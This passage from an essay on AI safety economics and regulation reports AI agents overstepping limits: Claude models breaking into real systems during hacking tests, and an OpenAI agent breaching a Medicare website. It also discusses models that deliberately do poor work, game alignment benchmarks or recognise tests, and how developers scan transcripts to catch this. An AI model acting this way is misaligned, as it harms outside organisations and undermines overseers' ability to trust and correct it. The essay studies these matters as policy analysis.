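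Developers are also big users of their own models. According to Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Anthropic would suffer if Claude deliberately did slightly poor work across thousands of these tasks, a danger the company considers in its risk report. Unlike an outside customer, Anthropic can also examine the model's internal activity and training. This may help explain why Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of misalignment risks from agents that developers use internally. But the agent that entered the Medicare website was one of OpenAI's internal agents, and OpenAI didn't notice the breach until weeks later.

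### Steerable agents and visible incidents

Businesses and armies want agents they can steer, so their spending may fund alignment as a by-product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that support this hope, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

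Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and another from British government testing, to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A wholesaler's agent with the same faults might delete records to finish a job, so a fix that wholesalers pay for would also protect other people. But the wholesaler would have no reason to complain about a hidden goal that never interferes with its work.

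Incidents can make such flaws visible and expensive. Cotra notes that after the recent incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety. Buyers may react too. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted by Coker, warns companies that they probably can't see what their agents are doing to other people's systems unless they monitor the agents as they run.

An incident can't change anyone's mind until somebody finds it. Anthropic found three of its four cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It discovered the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR. Preparing for outside scrutiny had exposed the failure before METR read any transcripts. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million most suspicious ones, and found nothing else as serious.

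People can also disagree about what an incident means. Anthropic told Congress that its cases were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then backed away from that statement. The explanation had some merit, because Claude had been misinformed about where it was, but it was also the more convenient one for Anthropic. If a model behaved well until nobody could stop it, there would be no earlier, minor incident to learn from.

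### Why company leaders ask for binding rules

At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Sam Altman called for strong global standards for AI safeguards. That month, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. In Part 2, published in November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

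A company might want a rule that it would not follow alone. Suppose two developers each value 60 days of extra testing at $400 million, including the lower risk of lawsuits and the concerns of their founders and staff. If both wait, each loses $200 million in delayed sales, for a net gain of $200 million. If only one waits, it loses $1 billion as customers move to its rival, for a net loss of $600 million. Neither will wait alone, though both would gain from a law that required both to wait.

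A less flattering explanation is "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that term for Amodei's November plan. Large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors can. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill gives this suspicion some support, because the bill would have overridden parts of state law and Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

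Both explanations could be true. The leaders' proposals still support the neglect argument, since they imply that competition for customers does not reward enough caution. Giving evaluators access and slowing training are stronger evidence of concern than speeches, because companies that do these things sacrifice something before any law requires it.

### When a product looks safer than it is

Meeting buyers' demands could make the remaining problems harder to see. Buyers reward good test results and fewer visible failures, and a developer can deliver both without fixing what causes the failures. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models better aligned or just taught them to game alignment benchmarks.

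Fewer visible failures can also lead customers to drop their own precautions. Suppose an agent makes an obvious mistake in one of every 100 tasks, and each mistake costs $500. It also has a hidden fault that causes $5 million of damage in one of every 100,000 tasks. Without checks, the mistakes cost an average of $5 per task and the hidden fault $50. Staff who approve each action catch 90% of both, which reduces the average loss to $5.50 per task. The developer then eliminates the obvious mistakes. The customer sees a nearly perfect record, stops the approvals, and loses an average of $50 per task, about nine times as much as before.

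These numbers are invented, and a developer that removes obvious mistakes may reduce hidden ones too. The danger depends on whether the customer takes a clean record as evidence that hidden faults are absent, when the record would not have shown them. Governments could make the same mistake. The Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027, and a year without incidents might have weakened that case even if the risk had grown. Leaving known faults in place to alarm politicians would be a poor solution, since people could get hurt and the politicians might still do nothing.

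### Neglected problems that may not be worth the effort

A problem can be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it, so tractability (how much of a problem extra work would solve) matters as much as neglect.

Suppose a foundation has $1 million to spend on one of two problems, with all figures here invented. Loss of control causes an expected $10 billion of harm a year and nobody else is working on it, but the only available idea has a one in 100,000 chance of solving it, so the grant would prevent an expected $100,000 of harm a year. AI models that make up contract terms cause $100 million of harm a year. Developers already work on that problem, but the grant would cut the harm by a further 1%, or $1 million a year, so it is the better choice. If someone had an idea with a one in 1,000 chance of preventing loss of control, the grant would prevent an expected $10 million of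 harm a year, and loss of control would be the better choice by far.

Incidents like the Medicare breach look fairly tractable, because developers already know how to restrict an agent's internet access and could agree to warn victims within days. Research on models that recognise tests is harder, but researchers can already suppress some of the internal signals linked to recognising a test and see whether the model behaves differently. It is much less clear what experiment would show whether a model can suffer. Limits on concentrated power depend heavily on laws and institutions, so a constitutional lawyer may be able to contribute more than a machine learning engineer.

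Some of the research that buyers neglect already has other funders, such as Britain's Alignment Project. Developers' priorities can also change quickly. Agent-containment work that had few backers in 2025 may attract plenty of money after the incidents of 2026, so a foundation choosing a three-year project has to guess what developers will be paying for when it ends.
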